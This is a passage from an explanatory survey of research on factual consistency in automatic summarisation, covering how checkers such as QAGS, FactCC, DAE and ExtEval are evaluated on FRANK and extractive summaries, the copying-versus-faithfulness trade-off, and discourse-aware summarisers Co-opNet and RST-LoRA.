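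4. The program compares the two answers by the words they share and averages the results over all questions.

The comparison uses the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × (words in common) ÷ (words in the first answer + words in the second)

"Dean Marney" and "Ross Wallace" share no words, so they score 0. The method can also penalise correct answers. Durmus and colleagues mention the pair "Donald Trump" and "the President of the United States Donald Trump", which scores only 0.4 if every word counts.

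Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) developed QAGS in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*. QAGS differs mainly in the third step, where it answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. One summary of a rugby report credited Kevin Sinfield with his first try of the season. When asked who scored the try, the model answered "Kevin Sinfield" from the summary and "Joel Moon" from the report.

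### Why a simple correlation misleads

Pagnoni and colleagues tested each measure by comparing its scores with human scores, which were the average of the judgements on a summary's sentences. Correlating the two across all 2,250 summaries can be misleading because the systems differ greatly in quality. A measure can correlate well with human scores because its scores reflect these differences, even if it can't distinguish a good summary from a bad one by the same system.

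| Summary | System | Human score | Checker's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | A | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 3 | B | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 4 | B | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Over all four summaries, the Pearson correlation (which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line) is 0.71, because both sets of scores are higher for system A. Yet within each system the checker prefers the worse summary. A partial correlation removes the difference between systems. It subtracts each system's average from its scores and then correlates what remains:

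partial correlation = correlation of (human score − system's average human score) with (checker's score − system's average checker's score)

In the example, the human scores become 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.1, and the checker's scores become −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1, so the partial correlation is −1. In FRANK, the groups are the nine combinations of system and dataset. Without the correction, FEQA's scores seemed to rise with the human scores, but within each group the two were hardly related.

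The table gives Pearson partial correlations and, for the combined data, Spearman partial correlations. BERTScore here compares the summary with the source article rather than with a reference summary.

| Measure | Pearson, all data | Spearman, all data | Pearson, CNN/DailyMail | Pearson, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore (precision) | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| FactCC | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
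| DAE | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| QAGS | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| FEQA | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

(The running text gives BERTScore a Spearman correlation of 0.35, which is in fact its Pearson correlation on CNN/DailyMail.)

All the correlations are low. By Pearson correlation, neither FactCC nor DAE did much better than ROUGE-1, although ROUGE doesn't use the source. The two question-based checkers did much worse than in their developers' own tests on CNN/DailyMail, where QAGS had a correlation of 0.55 with human judgements and FEQA 0.32. Durmus and colleagues had pooled sentences from several systems, so differences between systems may have raised FEQA's figure. This can't explain the drop for QAGS, because Wang and colleagues had used summaries from only one system per dataset. QAGS may have done worse partly because the FRANK test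 used 10 questions per summary instead of 20. In Wang and colleagues' own experiments, that change alone lowered the correlation from 0.55 to 0.41.

### Which errors the measures missed

Pagnoni and colleagues then recalculated the partial correlation, leaving out one group of errors at a time. If the correlation falls when discourse errors are left out, the measure had been detecting them. If it rises, the measure had been scoring summaries with those errors too high.

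Of all the measures, DAE's correlation depended most on discourse errors. FactCC's correlation hardly changed when discourse errors were removed, but FactCC was the best at detecting errors within single statements. FEQA and QAGS both had a negative result for discourse errors. BERTScore's high overall correlation came mainly from unverifiable content, such as out-of-article errors.

FactCC's result follows from its design. It checks each summary sentence separately, so, as Kryściński and colleagues had noted, it cannot handle wrong coreference or inconsistent times across several sentences. For example, "They say a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely this year" agrees with the article on its own, and a checker needs the preceding summary sentence to see that "they" has no antecedent. FactCC's training did include pronoun errors, but these were random swaps, such as "your" for "his", which are often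 visible within the sentence. Goyal and Durrett (2021) likewise found that simple artificial errors did not resemble the mistakes that models made on XSum.

The question-based checkers have a different problem. Their questions cover names and noun phrases, but not relations such as "because". For the sentence about the older patients, the questions might be who stopped taking the drug and what the drug reduced. The summary and the source give the same answers, "older patients" and "pain", so the checker misses the false cause. Pagnoni and colleagues likewise suspect that the checkers miss such errors because their training questions focus on entities.

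DAE's success is harder to interpret. The tested version accepted only 128 tokens (words or parts of words) for the article and summary together, so it couldn't check links in the summary against most of a typical CNN/DailyMail article. Some of its correlation with discourse errors may therefore come from features of the summary itself, such as an awkwardly placed pronoun.

The main weakness of the comparison is that it includes few discourse link errors. Across all systems, 10% of the faulty summaries had a coreference error and only 3% had a discourse link error. In *FineSurE*, Song, Su and colleagues (2024) later trained a classifier on 3,885 sentences from FRANK, only 41 of them labelled as discourse link errors. The results for "discourse errors" therefore mainly reflect coreference errors. They are reasonable evidence that the checkers of 2019 and 2020 missed bad references, but little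 evidence about how those checkers handled false causes or a false order of events.

The summarisers were also old, even the pretrained ones. FactCC, DAE and QAGS detected errors on CNN/DailyMail much better in systems without pretraining than in BERTSum and BART. Pagnoni and colleagues take this as a sign that the artificial errors in the training data resembled the mistakes of older systems. A checker that did well on older systems may do worse on the subtler errors of newer ones.

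### What later checkers do with the same types

Language models used as judges are much better than the 2020 checkers at deciding whether a sentence contains an error. Song and colleagues asked GPT-4-turbo to check each sentence and name the type of any error. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on faulty and correct sentences, was 86.4% on FRANK, and GPT-4o reached 91.8%. In *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators*, Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2025) obtained 87.7% with a much smaller model they had trained for the task.

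Naming the error was harder. The table shows how often the judges in Song and colleagues' study chose the same type as the annotators.

| Judge | Entity | Coreference | Discourse link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| BART, trained on FRANK | 36.9% | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 63.7% | 37.8% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 44.0% | 42.3% |

A judge may notice an error but assign it the wrong type, and the annotators often disagreed about types as well. When they disagreed about a discourse link error, they tended to confuse it with a predicate or entity error.

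Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, avoided this uncertainty by creating the errors themselves, so they knew each error's type in advance. To make a discourse link error, they reversed the causal or temporal relation between two events and left the events unchanged. Their benchmark keeps FRANK's types except grammatical errors. General-purpose language models correctly named at most 27% of the discourse link errors. GPT-5 named 17% and o3 named none (both are OpenAI models from 2025). Two small models that the researchers trained on errors of the same kind scored 87% and 89%. The percentages suggest that the test contained only about 30 such errors, and newer general models may do better. Still, the gap indicates that a checker can learn to recognise false links if its training data contain enough of them.

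Several other projects have kept both discourse categories. *Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback* (2024) uses all seven types, and Zhong and Litman apply them to summaries of long documents. *Annotating and Detecting Fine-grained Factual Errors for Dialogue Summarization* (2023) adapts both the types and the annotation website to conversations. Wang, Wang and colleagues at Microsoft examined 34 faulty outputs from a sample of 500 and kept both categories in *Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service* (2024). Their example of a discourse link error can be corrected just by swapping two sentences. *AMRFact* (2023) keeps only one of the categories, as its artificial training errors include false discourse links but not coreference errors.

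Other studies reuse FRANK's data or error types in ways that hide discourse errors. *TRUE* (2022) reduces the labels to consistent or inconsistent. *FRSUM* (2022) has no separate category for either kind of discourse error, and *Identifying Factual Inconsistencies in Summaries* (2024) counts discourse link errors as predicate errors. Combining labels from different projects is also risky. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) combined nine annotated datasets and found that the mix of error types could differ between them even when the summaries came from the same models.

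## Summaries made only of copied sentences can still mislead

FRANK contains few false links between statements, and they are mixed in with invented names, wrong verbs and other errors. They are easier to study separately in extractive summaries. If a program only copies sentences or clauses, every word comes from the source, so any error must come from which pieces it chose or how they fit together. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) examined 1,600 such summaries in *Extractive is not Faithful* and found problems in 30.3% of them. Most of these problems were links to something the summary had left out, and at most about 5% of the summaries contained a false link.

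### Five problems

Zhang and colleagues illustrate most of their categories with a CNN article about Mount Everest. Slightly shortened, the relevant statements are:

1. Most climbers who attempt Everest do not reach the top.
2. But they do leave their trash, thousands of pounds of it.
3. That's why an Indian army team plans to climb the mountain and collect at least 4,000 kilograms of waste.
4. More than 200 climbers have died attempting to climb the peak.
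5. The Indian expedition isn't the first attempt to clean up the trash.

| Problem | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | A pronoun, or a phrase such as "the man", refers to something else than in the source. | Statement 3 directly follows statement 1, so "that" means the climbers' failure to reach the top. |
| Incomplete coreference | Such an expression has no clear referent. | The summary begins with statement 3 and never gives the reason. |
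| Incorrect discourse | A sentence or clause seems to be linked to its neighbour in a way that the source does not support. | "More than 200 climbers have died" comes just before "to clean up the trash". |
| Incomplete discourse | A sentence or clause lacks the neighbour it needs. | The summary begins with "But they do leave their trash." |
| Other misleading information | The links are sound, but the selection gives a wrong impression. | A report on a steak-eating contest loses its winner (see below). |

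In the incorrect discourse example, a reader will conclude that 200 people died collecting rubbish. The two clauses come from different sentences, and the program cut the words describing what the climbers were really doing. Pagnoni and colleagues call this a discourse link error.

In the steak contest, a 124-pound woman easily beat teams of football players and wrestlers. One summary kept the sentences about the "hulking" players, the one-sided result and the 13 pounds of steak but left out every sentence that mentioned her, so it reads as if the players had won.

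For systems that copy whole sentences, Zhang and colleagues counted a discourse problem only if the sentence had a linking term such as "but" or "also". They left out links that readers infer without a linking term, as in the passage about Darwin, because these were rare in their data and hard to label consistently.

### How often the problems occur

Zhang and colleagues took 100 random articles from the CNN/DailyMail test set and collected summaries of each from 16 extractive systems. All the summaries kept the extracted text in its original order, so the study does not cover true statements arranged in a false order, which the later benchmark MontageLie tests. Two annotators from a team of four, all with experience in language processing research, labelled each summary independently and resolved disagreements about coreference and discourse by discussion. Whether a summary was otherwise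 misleading was more a matter of opinion, so the study counted that label only if both annotators gave it. Both did so for 79 of the 149 summaries that at least one annotator had marked as misleading in this way.

| Problem | Summaries | Share of 1,600 | Does the source still entail the summary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | 63 | 3.9% | no |
| Incomplete coreference | 247 | 15.4% | usually |
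| Incorrect discourse | 18 | 1.1% | no |
| Incomplete discourse | 171 | 10.7% | usually |
| Other misleading information | 79 | 4.9% | usually |
| At least one problem | 484 | 30.3% | |

(Some summaries had several problems, so the rows add up to more than 484.)

The two worst systems were "oracles", which nobody could use in practice because they need the human-written reference summary. An oracle picks the pieces of the article that give the highest ROUGE score against that reference, to show the best score extraction could reach. The oracle that picked clauses averaged 1.04 types of problem per summary, and the one that picked whole sentences averaged 0.63. Lead3, which takes the first three sentences of the article, averaged 0.05.

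ROUGE measures shared words, not whether a summary keeps a sentence next to the one it depends on. The sentence oracle often took sentences from the middle of an article, where a pronoun or a "but" is more likely to refer back to something the summary left out. The clause oracle, which could also cut inside sentences, produced the most incorrect discourse, even though it was the only one of the 16 systems that explicitly used RST. Lead3 copies an unbroken passage from the start of the article, so nearly all the links stay intact, though the third sentence occasionally depends on the fourth.

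Systems with low ROUGE scores can also produce misleading summaries. A version of Textrank, which ranks sentences by their similarity to one another, had the lowest ROUGE-2 score of all the systems and still averaged 0.58 types of problem per summary.

The oracles raise the overall rate somewhat. The averages for each system imply that 23% to 29% of the summaries by the other 14 systems had a problem. The rate may differ for other kinds of text. Zhang and colleagues checked only 23 summaries of medical papers, all by an oracle, and found nine problems, five of them incomplete coreference.

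An earlier study had found a similar pattern. Kaspersson, Smith and colleagues (2012), in *This also affects the context*, had judges mark errors in extractive summaries of 30 texts, each shortened to five different degrees. Missing context and broken references were the most common errors. The number of errors varied with how much the program had cut, linearly for some types of error and in a U-shape for others.

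### ExtEval: a checker for copied text

Zhang and colleagues also built an automatic checker, ExtEval, which adds up the results of four tests.

- **Incorrect coreference.** A coreference program groups the expressions that stand for the same thing, once in the source and once in the summary. The test gives 1 if an expression belongs to a different group in the summary, and otherwise 0.
- **Incomplete coreference.** The test gives 1 if a group in the summary starts with a pronoun or a phrase such as "the man", although the source had introduced the same thing earlier.
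- **Incomplete discourse.** The test gives 1 if the summary has a linking term without the sentence it needs, or a clause without the preceding clause of its sentence. It also catches incorrect discourse but cannot tell the two apart.
- **Sentiment bias.** A sentiment program rates how positive each sentence is. The result is the difference between the average for the summary and the average for the source, a number between 0 and 1.

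The total runs from 0 to 4, and higher is worse. The summary "But they do leave their trash" should get 1 for "they" and 1 for "but", plus any difference in sentiment.

The table shows the Pearson correlation of each measure with the human labels over all 1,600 summaries. A positive number means the measure gave worse scores to summaries with the problem. QuestEval is a question-based checker, and BERTScore compares the summary with the source.

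| Measure | All problems | Incorrect coreference | Incomplete coreference | Incorrect discourse | Incomplete discourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | −0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.07 | −0.14 |
| DAE | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| FactCC | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| QuestEval | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.14 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| BERTScore (precision) | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| ExtEval, total | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
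| ExtEval, matching test only | n/a | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.61 |

FactCC and DAE did badly because both check each summary sentence separately. FactCC's 0.24 for incorrect discourse is based on only 18 cases. Many of these came from the clause oracle, whose sentence fragments FactCC may have classified as wrong for reasons other than incorrect discourse.

ExtEval's lead is probably smaller than it appears in the table. Its lists of pronouns and linking terms contain those that were frequent in this same dataset. The annotators also worked with coloured highlights from the coreference program that ExtEval uses, although they were told to treat the highlights with caution. On SummEval, an existing dataset with expert ratings of four extractive systems, ExtEval's Spearman correlation with the ratings of individual summaries was only 0.16, against 0.14 for BERTScore.

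ExtEval is more useful for finding particular errors to correct. It flagged 32 cases of incorrect coreference, of which 28 were real, though it missed more than half of the cases the annotators had found. Zhang and colleagues tried to repair the 28 with a program that replaced each faulty expression with the first mention of the right person or thing in the source. This worked in 16 cases.

### Does a missing link make a summary unfaithful?

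The main objection to the 30.3% figure is that it combines false statements with merely unclear ones. Only incorrect coreference and incorrect discourse break entailment by definition. Together they account for 81 labels, so they affect at most 5.1% of the summaries. At least 83% of the summaries with a problem had only incomplete links or a misleading selection. Zhang and colleagues accept that these problems are less severe than false statements, and they use "broad unfaithfulness" to cover both.

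The choice of definition also changes the comparison with abstractive summaries. Zhang and colleagues cite FRANK's error rate of about 42% on CNN/DailyMail and conclude that extraction has fewer problems. But FRANK's annotators also counted pronouns that refer to nothing. By that standard, 15% to 21% of the extractive summaries had an error, not far below the 24% for BART, the best abstractive system in FRANK. The comparison is rough because the articles differed and FRANK's crowd workers often overlooked such pronouns.

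Incomplete links matter because the omission that leaves one link incomplete can make another false. Two of the Everest summaries leave out statement 2 but keep "That's why". In one of them, statement 1 comes just before it and supplies a false reason, while in the other, nothing before it supplies a reason. A program that often leaves links incomplete will therefore sometimes create false ones by accident.

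Some cases in the "incomplete" category are also plainly false. One CNN article says that, according to early news reports, the Busby sisters were the first all-female quintuplets born in the US. It then corrects this, because a reader had found a set born in Texas in 1959. The clause oracle copied only "the Busby girls were the first all-female quintuplets". Zhang and colleagues label this incomplete discourse because "born in the U.S." is missing. But the summary also omits the attribution to early reports and the correction, so it states as fact a claim the article refutes.

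In *The Impact of Cohesion Errors in Extraction Based Summaries*, Rennes and Jönsson tracked the eyes of 23 students as they read four extractive summaries, each a third as long as the original. Adjusted for the size of the passage, the students' eyes stopped about 8.7 times on sentences with missing context and 6.1 times on pronouns without a referent, compared with 1.3 times on the rest of the text. They stopped only 2.3 times on pronouns with a wrong referent, and readers did not always notice these errors. Rennes and Jönsson conclude that cohesion errors make reading take more effort but do not reduce comprehension. However, they did not test comprehension with questions, and the texts had only four wrong pronouns. The result fits the view that a false link is worse than a missing one, because a reader has less reason to stop and check it.

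The 5% figure is thus the better estimate of how often these summaries were inconsistent with their source, although the quintuplets show that it is somewhat too low. The 30.3% figure is closer to the share of summaries an editor would want to correct.

### Copying as a cure for hallucination

Copying has an advantage even at the higher figure, and several studies have found that summaries become more consistent the more they copy. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) split training data into quarters by how much of each reference summary came from the source, and trained a separate BART model on each. They measured copying by coverage, the percentage of a summary's words that occur in the source. Between the model that copied least and the one that copied most, coverage on Gigaword headlines rose from 50% to 87%, and the share of summaries judged faithful rose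 from 72% to 89%. On how-to articles from WikiHow, coverage rose from 81% to 90% and faithfulness from 68% to 91%.

A new method can therefore look more faithful just because it copies more. Ladhak and colleagues correct for this with a measure they call effective faithfulness:

effective faithfulness = faithfulness of the system − faithfulness of ordinary models with the same coverage

Loss truncation, which drops the training examples a model predicts worst, raised faithfulness on Gigaword from 83.3% to 87.2% and coverage from 76% to 80%. Linear interpolation between the two nearest ordinary models gives 87.8% faithfulness at 80% coverage, so the effective faithfulness of loss truncation is about −0.6 points.

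The trade-off can be improved, however. Ladhak and colleagues retrained FactCC on human judgements, then chose from four candidate summaries the most reworded one that FactCC classified as faithful. The chosen summaries scored 84.2% for faithfulness at a coverage of only 65%, about 2.5 points above the trade-off line.

Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, varied how much BART copied without retraining it. When the model chose its words, they applied a penalty or reward that grew steeply with the length of each copied passage. They use "factuality" to mean factual consistency. As rewording rose from 10% to 71% on their scale, the share of consistent sentences from a model trained on CNN/DailyMail fell from 95% to 77%. The training data also made a large difference at the same level of copying. At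 50% rewording, their trend lines put this model at 84% and one trained on XSum at 57%.

Neither study tests the links between sentences very well. Ladhak and colleagues studied summaries that were single sentences or headlines, and Dreyer and colleagues asked annotators about one sentence at a time, with the rest of the summary shown as context. The trade-off they measured mainly concerns errors within statements. Copying whole sentences prevents those errors, but Zhang and colleagues' results show that others can remain.

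Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, had four more recent language models answer questions from supplied texts. In one version, the model could only select and order sentences from the text, which made some answers disjointed. In another, it could add short transitions between the copied sentences. A language model then compared the answers and rated them for, among other things, what the researchers call "causal" hallucinations. For three of the four models, the answers with transitions got clearly worse ratings than the strictly copied ones on all three datasets. For the smallest model, their ratings were slightly better. If these ratings were accurate, the added transitions introduced errors.

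Copied text is also easier to check. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers that ranged from direct quotations to free rewording. People found the reworded answers up to 200% more useful but took up to three times as long to verify them. Worledge and colleagues point out that a reader checking an exact quotation only has to make sure it is not out of context. The Everest summaries would pass a word-for-word comparison with the article, but a reader would have to look at the surrounding sentences to find out why the climbers died.

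## Building summarisers with discourse structure: Co-opNet and RST-LoRA

Copying keeps a summary's facts close to the source but can break the links between its sentences. Several research groups have instead let the summariser reword freely but given it explicit information about discourse. One of their systems, Co-opNet, uses this information to choose among finished summaries, while another, RST-LoRA, uses it to train the model that writes them. Human readers judged both systems' summaries more consistent than those from the same model without discourse information. However, the samples were small, and neither study tested whether the discourse information caused the gain.

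### How Co-opNet chooses an abstract

Gabriel, Bosselut and colleagues (2019), in *Discourse Understanding and Factual Consistency in Abstractive Summarization*, built Co-opNet to write the abstract of a scientific paper from its introduction. They chose abstracts because these have several sentences and usually follow a conventional order. The generator is a GPT-2 language model that they fine-tuned on pairs of introductions and abstracts. It takes up to 800 tokens of an introduction and writes 20 or 30 candidate abstracts, picking each token at random from the four most probable. A second model, the discriminator, then scores the candidates.

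Another way to choose a candidate is to take the one the generator gives the highest probability. But candidates with factual errors and little structure often had higher probabilities than better ones, so Gabriel and colleagues tried four additional scores.

The first is coverage. A classifier gives each sentence one of five roles: background, objective, method, result or other. The score (with natural logarithms, as in all the formulas here) is

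coverage = log (number of different roles in the abstract ÷ 5)

An abstract with background, a method and a result gets log(3/5), or −0.51. Without the result it gets log(2/5), or −0.92.

The order score uses the same roles and a hand-written list of which role may follow which. A method sentence may follow background, an objective or another method, for example, but background may follow only background. Each allowed pair of neighbouring sentences counts +1 and each forbidden pair −1. For n pairs, the score is

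order = log ((sum of the points + n) ÷ 2n)

This equals the logarithm of the share of pairs in an allowed order. Further rules favour abstracts that begin with background and end with a result.

For the adjacency score, SciBERT, a model trained on scientific papers, estimates how likely it is that two sentences stand next to each other in a real abstract:

adjacency = average of log P(adjacent) over all pairs of neighbouring sentences

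SciBERT learned to distinguish adjacent from non-adjacent sentence pairs using examples from human-written abstracts. It classified 87% of test pairs correctly for papers on language processing and 92% for biology papers.

Only the fourth score compares the abstract with the source. A BERT model, trained on passages that serve as evidence in scientific fact-checking, marks the important phrases, or salient spans, in a candidate. The score is

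factuality = log (salient spans that also occur in the source ÷ all salient spans in the abstract)

"Factuality" here means factual consistency. The score requires a summary to use the same words as the source, so a correct paraphrase counts as unsupported. It would also miss the moved cause in the faulty drug summary, because that summary's important phrases all occur in the source.

Each version of Co-opNet combines one of the four scores with the generator's own:

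total = 0.5 × (generator's average log-probability per token) + 0.5 × (one of the four scores)

Here is an invented example with two candidates of three sentences each.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Generator's average log-probability | −1.20 | −1.40 |
| Adjacency probabilities of the two pairs | 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.9 and 0.8 |
| Adjacency score | −0.95 | −0.16 |
| **Total with adjacency** | **−1.07** | **−0.78** |
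| Salient spans found in the source | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Factuality score | −0.22 | −0.92 |
| **Total with factuality** | **−0.71** | **−1.16** |

The generator alone would select A. Co-opNet also selects A with the factuality score, but with the adjacency score it selects B, whose sentences fit together better, even though most of B's important phrases are missing from the source.

### A gain in consistency without a check against the source

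Gabriel and colleagues had crowd workers compare abstracts for 100 papers on language processing. Three workers read each introduction with two abstracts, one chosen by the generator alone and one by Co-opNet, and judged which was better on four criteria. They could also declare a tie, which was sometimes the only sensible answer because both methods had picked the same abstract. The table gives the share of judgements favouring each method, and the rest were ties.

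| Criterion | Generator alone | Adjacency version | Generator alone | Factuality version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the introduction | 22.98% | 30.41% | 27.52% | 32.21% |
| Coherence | 23.81% | 34.01% | 30.87% | 32.21% |
| Rewording instead of copying | 20.41% | 38.10% | 27.33% | 35.33% |
| Overall quality | 25.00% | 31.08% | 30.87% | 32.21% |

On consistency, the adjacency version led the generator by 7.4 points and the factuality version by 4.7. So the adjacency score, which does not use the source, gained at least as much as the factuality score, which was designed to check against it. Copying doesn't explain this, since the workers also found that both versions reworded the source more than the generator's choices did.

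One possible explanation is that well-organised abstracts contain fewer errors. Half of the total score comes from the generator, which had access to the introduction, so adjacency was only used to choose among candidates that already fitted the source to some degree. Another possible explanation is that the workers rated abstracts as more accurate because they were well organised. Gabriel and colleagues describe a case that fits this second explanation better, in which both choices were faithful but only the adjacency version's read like an abstract. It opened with a plain statement of the problem, while the generator's choice opened with an awkward reference to a figure.

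The difference may also be due to chance. The percentages correspond to about 45 judgements against 34 for the adjacency version and 48 against 41 for the factuality version. If the workers had no preference and every judgement were independent, a gap at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time for the adjacency version and about half the time for the factuality version. The evidence is even weaker than this suggests, because each abstract received three judgements, so they were not independent.

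The researchers also filtered the results, keeping 50 of the 100 abstracts for each criterion. They left out hasty judgements and cases where fewer than two of the three workers agreed. This removes careless answers, but also abstracts on which careful readers differ. Each comparison had its own filtered sample, and no worker compared the adjacency version with the factuality version, so the figures don't show which of the two is better.

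The test of the factuality score may also have been unfair. For the human evaluation, Co-opNet selected abstracts using only the first 800 characters of an introduction (roughly 130 words) instead of 800 tokens. If the phrase check used the same short context, it counted phrases as invented when they appeared only later in the introduction.

In a separate comparison between human-written abstracts and those from the adjacency version of Co-opNet, the workers preferred the human abstract for consistency in 66.92% of judgements and Co-opNet's in 32.33%. The evaluation could therefore detect a large difference, and a large gap remained even though Co-opNet chose the best of 20 candidates.

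Adjacency is also a poor test for discourse link errors that reverse the order of events. In the training data, a sentence's partner could be either the sentence before it or the one after it, so training did not favour one order of two neighbouring sentences over the other. An abstract that reverses two steps of an experiment could therefore score as well as a correct one.

### From attention to RST-LoRA

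Co-opNet scores the structure of the abstract, while RST-LoRA uses the structure of the source. RST-LoRA grew out of RSTformer, which Liu, Wang and Demberg (2023) presented in *Incorporating Distributions of Discourse Structure for Long Document Abstractive Summarization*. They built RSTformer on Longformer, a Transformer for long texts.

A Transformer computes an attention score for each pair of words, which determines how much the representation of one draws on the other. RSTformer multiplies these scores by the probabilities that an RST parser gives to relations between the corresponding EDUs:

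attention weights = softmax (attention scores × relation probabilities)

The softmax function turns the products into positive weights that add up to 1. A Transformer calculates several sets of weights in parallel, and RSTformer assigns a different relation to each. Liu and colleagues used probabilities instead of the parser's single best tree because parsers make many mistakes, especially on unfamiliar kinds of text.

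For ten book chapters, three readers rated each summary from 1 to 5. RSTformer scored 2.97 for faithfulness, Longformer 2.50 and the human summaries 4.40. RSTformer also scored better than Longformer on SummaC, an entailment-based checker. But the version with named relations scored lower than the one that used only the probability of a link. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its freer wording.

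RSTformer requires training the whole model, which is expensive for large ones. Liu and Demberg (2024), in *RST-LoRA*, therefore added discourse to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper method that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction:

new weights = original weights + W_down × W_up

The two added matrices are long and narrow. For a 5,000 by 5,000 weight matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 25 million numbers. With a rank of 8, as in this study, W_down is 5,000 by 8 and W_up is 8 by 5,000, so LoRA adjusts only 80,000. In Vicuna, an open language model with 13 billion parameters, LoRA adjusted 6 million parameters in total, or about 0.05%.

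Ordinary LoRA treats every part of the source alike. If X stands for the representation of the input text, the two methods differ in one factor:

LoRA: output = original output + X · W_down · W_up

RST-LoRA: output = original output + (X × (1 + γ)) · W_down · W_up

The factor γ (gamma) comes from the parser. For every two EDUs and every relation, the parser estimates the probability that the first is the nucleus of the second. RST-LoRA averages these probabilities over all partners, which gives each EDU an importance value for each relation. For example, the parser might give unit 2 of the drug sentence, "but only in patients under 50", a probability of 0.9 of being the nucleus of a causal relation with unit 3, and 0 for any link with unit 1. A unit has no relation to itself, so the average over the three units would be 0.3, and RST-LoRA would multiply the representation of every token in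 unit 2 by 1.3. Unit 3 is a satellite with a value near 0, so its factor would stay near 1.

Averaging preserves how central a unit is and the kind of relation it is in, but not which other unit it is related to. Unit 2 would get the same value if it were the nucleus for unit 1 rather than for unit 3. The model therefore receives something closer to a list of important passages than to a tree. This could help it keep the age limit in a summary, but it does not directly indicate which cause belongs to which effect.

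### What RST-LoRA improved

Liu and Demberg tested four variants on three datasets: book chapters (BookSum), life-science papers with summaries for general readers (eLife) and documents from legal cases (Multi-LexSum). The average compression ratios, in the same order, are 16, 28 and 96. The legal sources average about 75,500 tokens, but this version of Vicuna accepts about 16,000, so most of a typical case could not have fitted into the model at once.

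The variants use either the parser's probability for each link or a yes-or-no value (yes if the probability is at least 0.5), and they either keep or drop the names of the relations. The table gives ROUGE-2 scores for Vicuna and includes ordinary LoRA and a random-value control for comparison.

| Version | BookSum | eLife | Multi-LexSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA without RST | 12.26 | 14.32 | 21.76 |
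| Yes or no, without relation names | 12.35 | 14.68 | 21.64 |
| Yes or no, with relation names | 12.66 | 14.72 | 22.70 |
| Probabilities, without relation names | 13.10 | 14.79 | 22.79 |
| Probabilities, with relation names | 13.24 | 14.92 | 23.19 |
| Random values instead of RST | 12.23 | 14.29 | 21.73 |

The probabilities and the relation names both raised ROUGE. To measure consistency, Liu and Demberg had three readers rate summaries of ten book chapters.

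| Summaries by | Faithfulness (1–5) | Informativeness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 4.67 | 4.83 |
| RST-LoRA | 3.17 | 3.90 |
| Vicuna, all weights fine-tuned | 2.77 | 2.57 |
| Vicuna, ordinary LoRA | 2.50 | 2.37 |
| GPT-4, with two examples in the prompt | 2.33 | 2.27 |

The raters did not know which system had written each summary, and they agreed well on faithfulness (Fleiss' kappa of 0.69). But ten chapters are too few for a precise estimate. RST-LoRA gained 0.67 points in faithfulness over ordinary LoRA and more than twice as much in informativeness. One would expect this pattern from a method that mainly marks important passages.

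Two automatic tests on larger samples agree with the readers' judgements. When GPT-4 rated summaries from the full test sets for faithfulness, it gave RST-LoRA between 4.1 and 4.4 and ordinary LoRA between 3.4 and 3.6. RST-LoRA also scored higher than full fine-tuning and ordinary LoRA on SummaC, though Liu and Demberg report this only as a chart. But SummaC is weak evidence about links between statements, because it did little better than guessing on MontageLie, a later test in which true events are presented in a false order.

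An eLife example shows the kind of link a good summary has to preserve. In an experiment on the cerebellum, rabbits learned to blink at a signal and then to blink again in response to their own first blink. RST-LoRA's summary correctly says that each blink triggered the next. GPT-4's summary says instead that the researchers wanted to know whether rabbits could learn complex, dance-like moves. A summary by ordinary LoRA would be a more useful comparison, but the paper does not give one for this case.

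### Random values, but no wrong trees

As controls, Liu and Demberg tried the random values in the table and a fixed pattern of alternating ones and zeros. None of these improved on ordinary LoRA. They also replaced part of the parser's output with random numbers. With 20% replaced, ROUGE-2 on the legal documents fell from 23.19 to 22.78, and with 40% replaced it fell to 21.76, the same as without RST. The gain in ROUGE therefore depends on the parser's output.

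The researchers scored all these controls with ROUGE alone. Neither human raters nor a consistency checker compared RST-LoRA with its random version, so it is unclear whether the trees caused its better faithfulness ratings. The same comparison is missing for RSTformer. With random values, RSTformer's ROUGE-2 score on eLife was 10.9, below Longformer's 13.3, but this is also a harsh test because random multipliers damage the attention scores that the model needs.

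The random-number control also doesn't show how the model would perform with a wrong tree. A stricter control would use a well-formed tree from another document, or keep the original tree but swap its relations. Another would replace RST with a simpler estimate of importance, such as a sentence's position or its similarity to the rest of the text. If that worked as well as RST, the benefit would come from marking important passages rather than from discourse relations.

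### Discourse in plans and prompts

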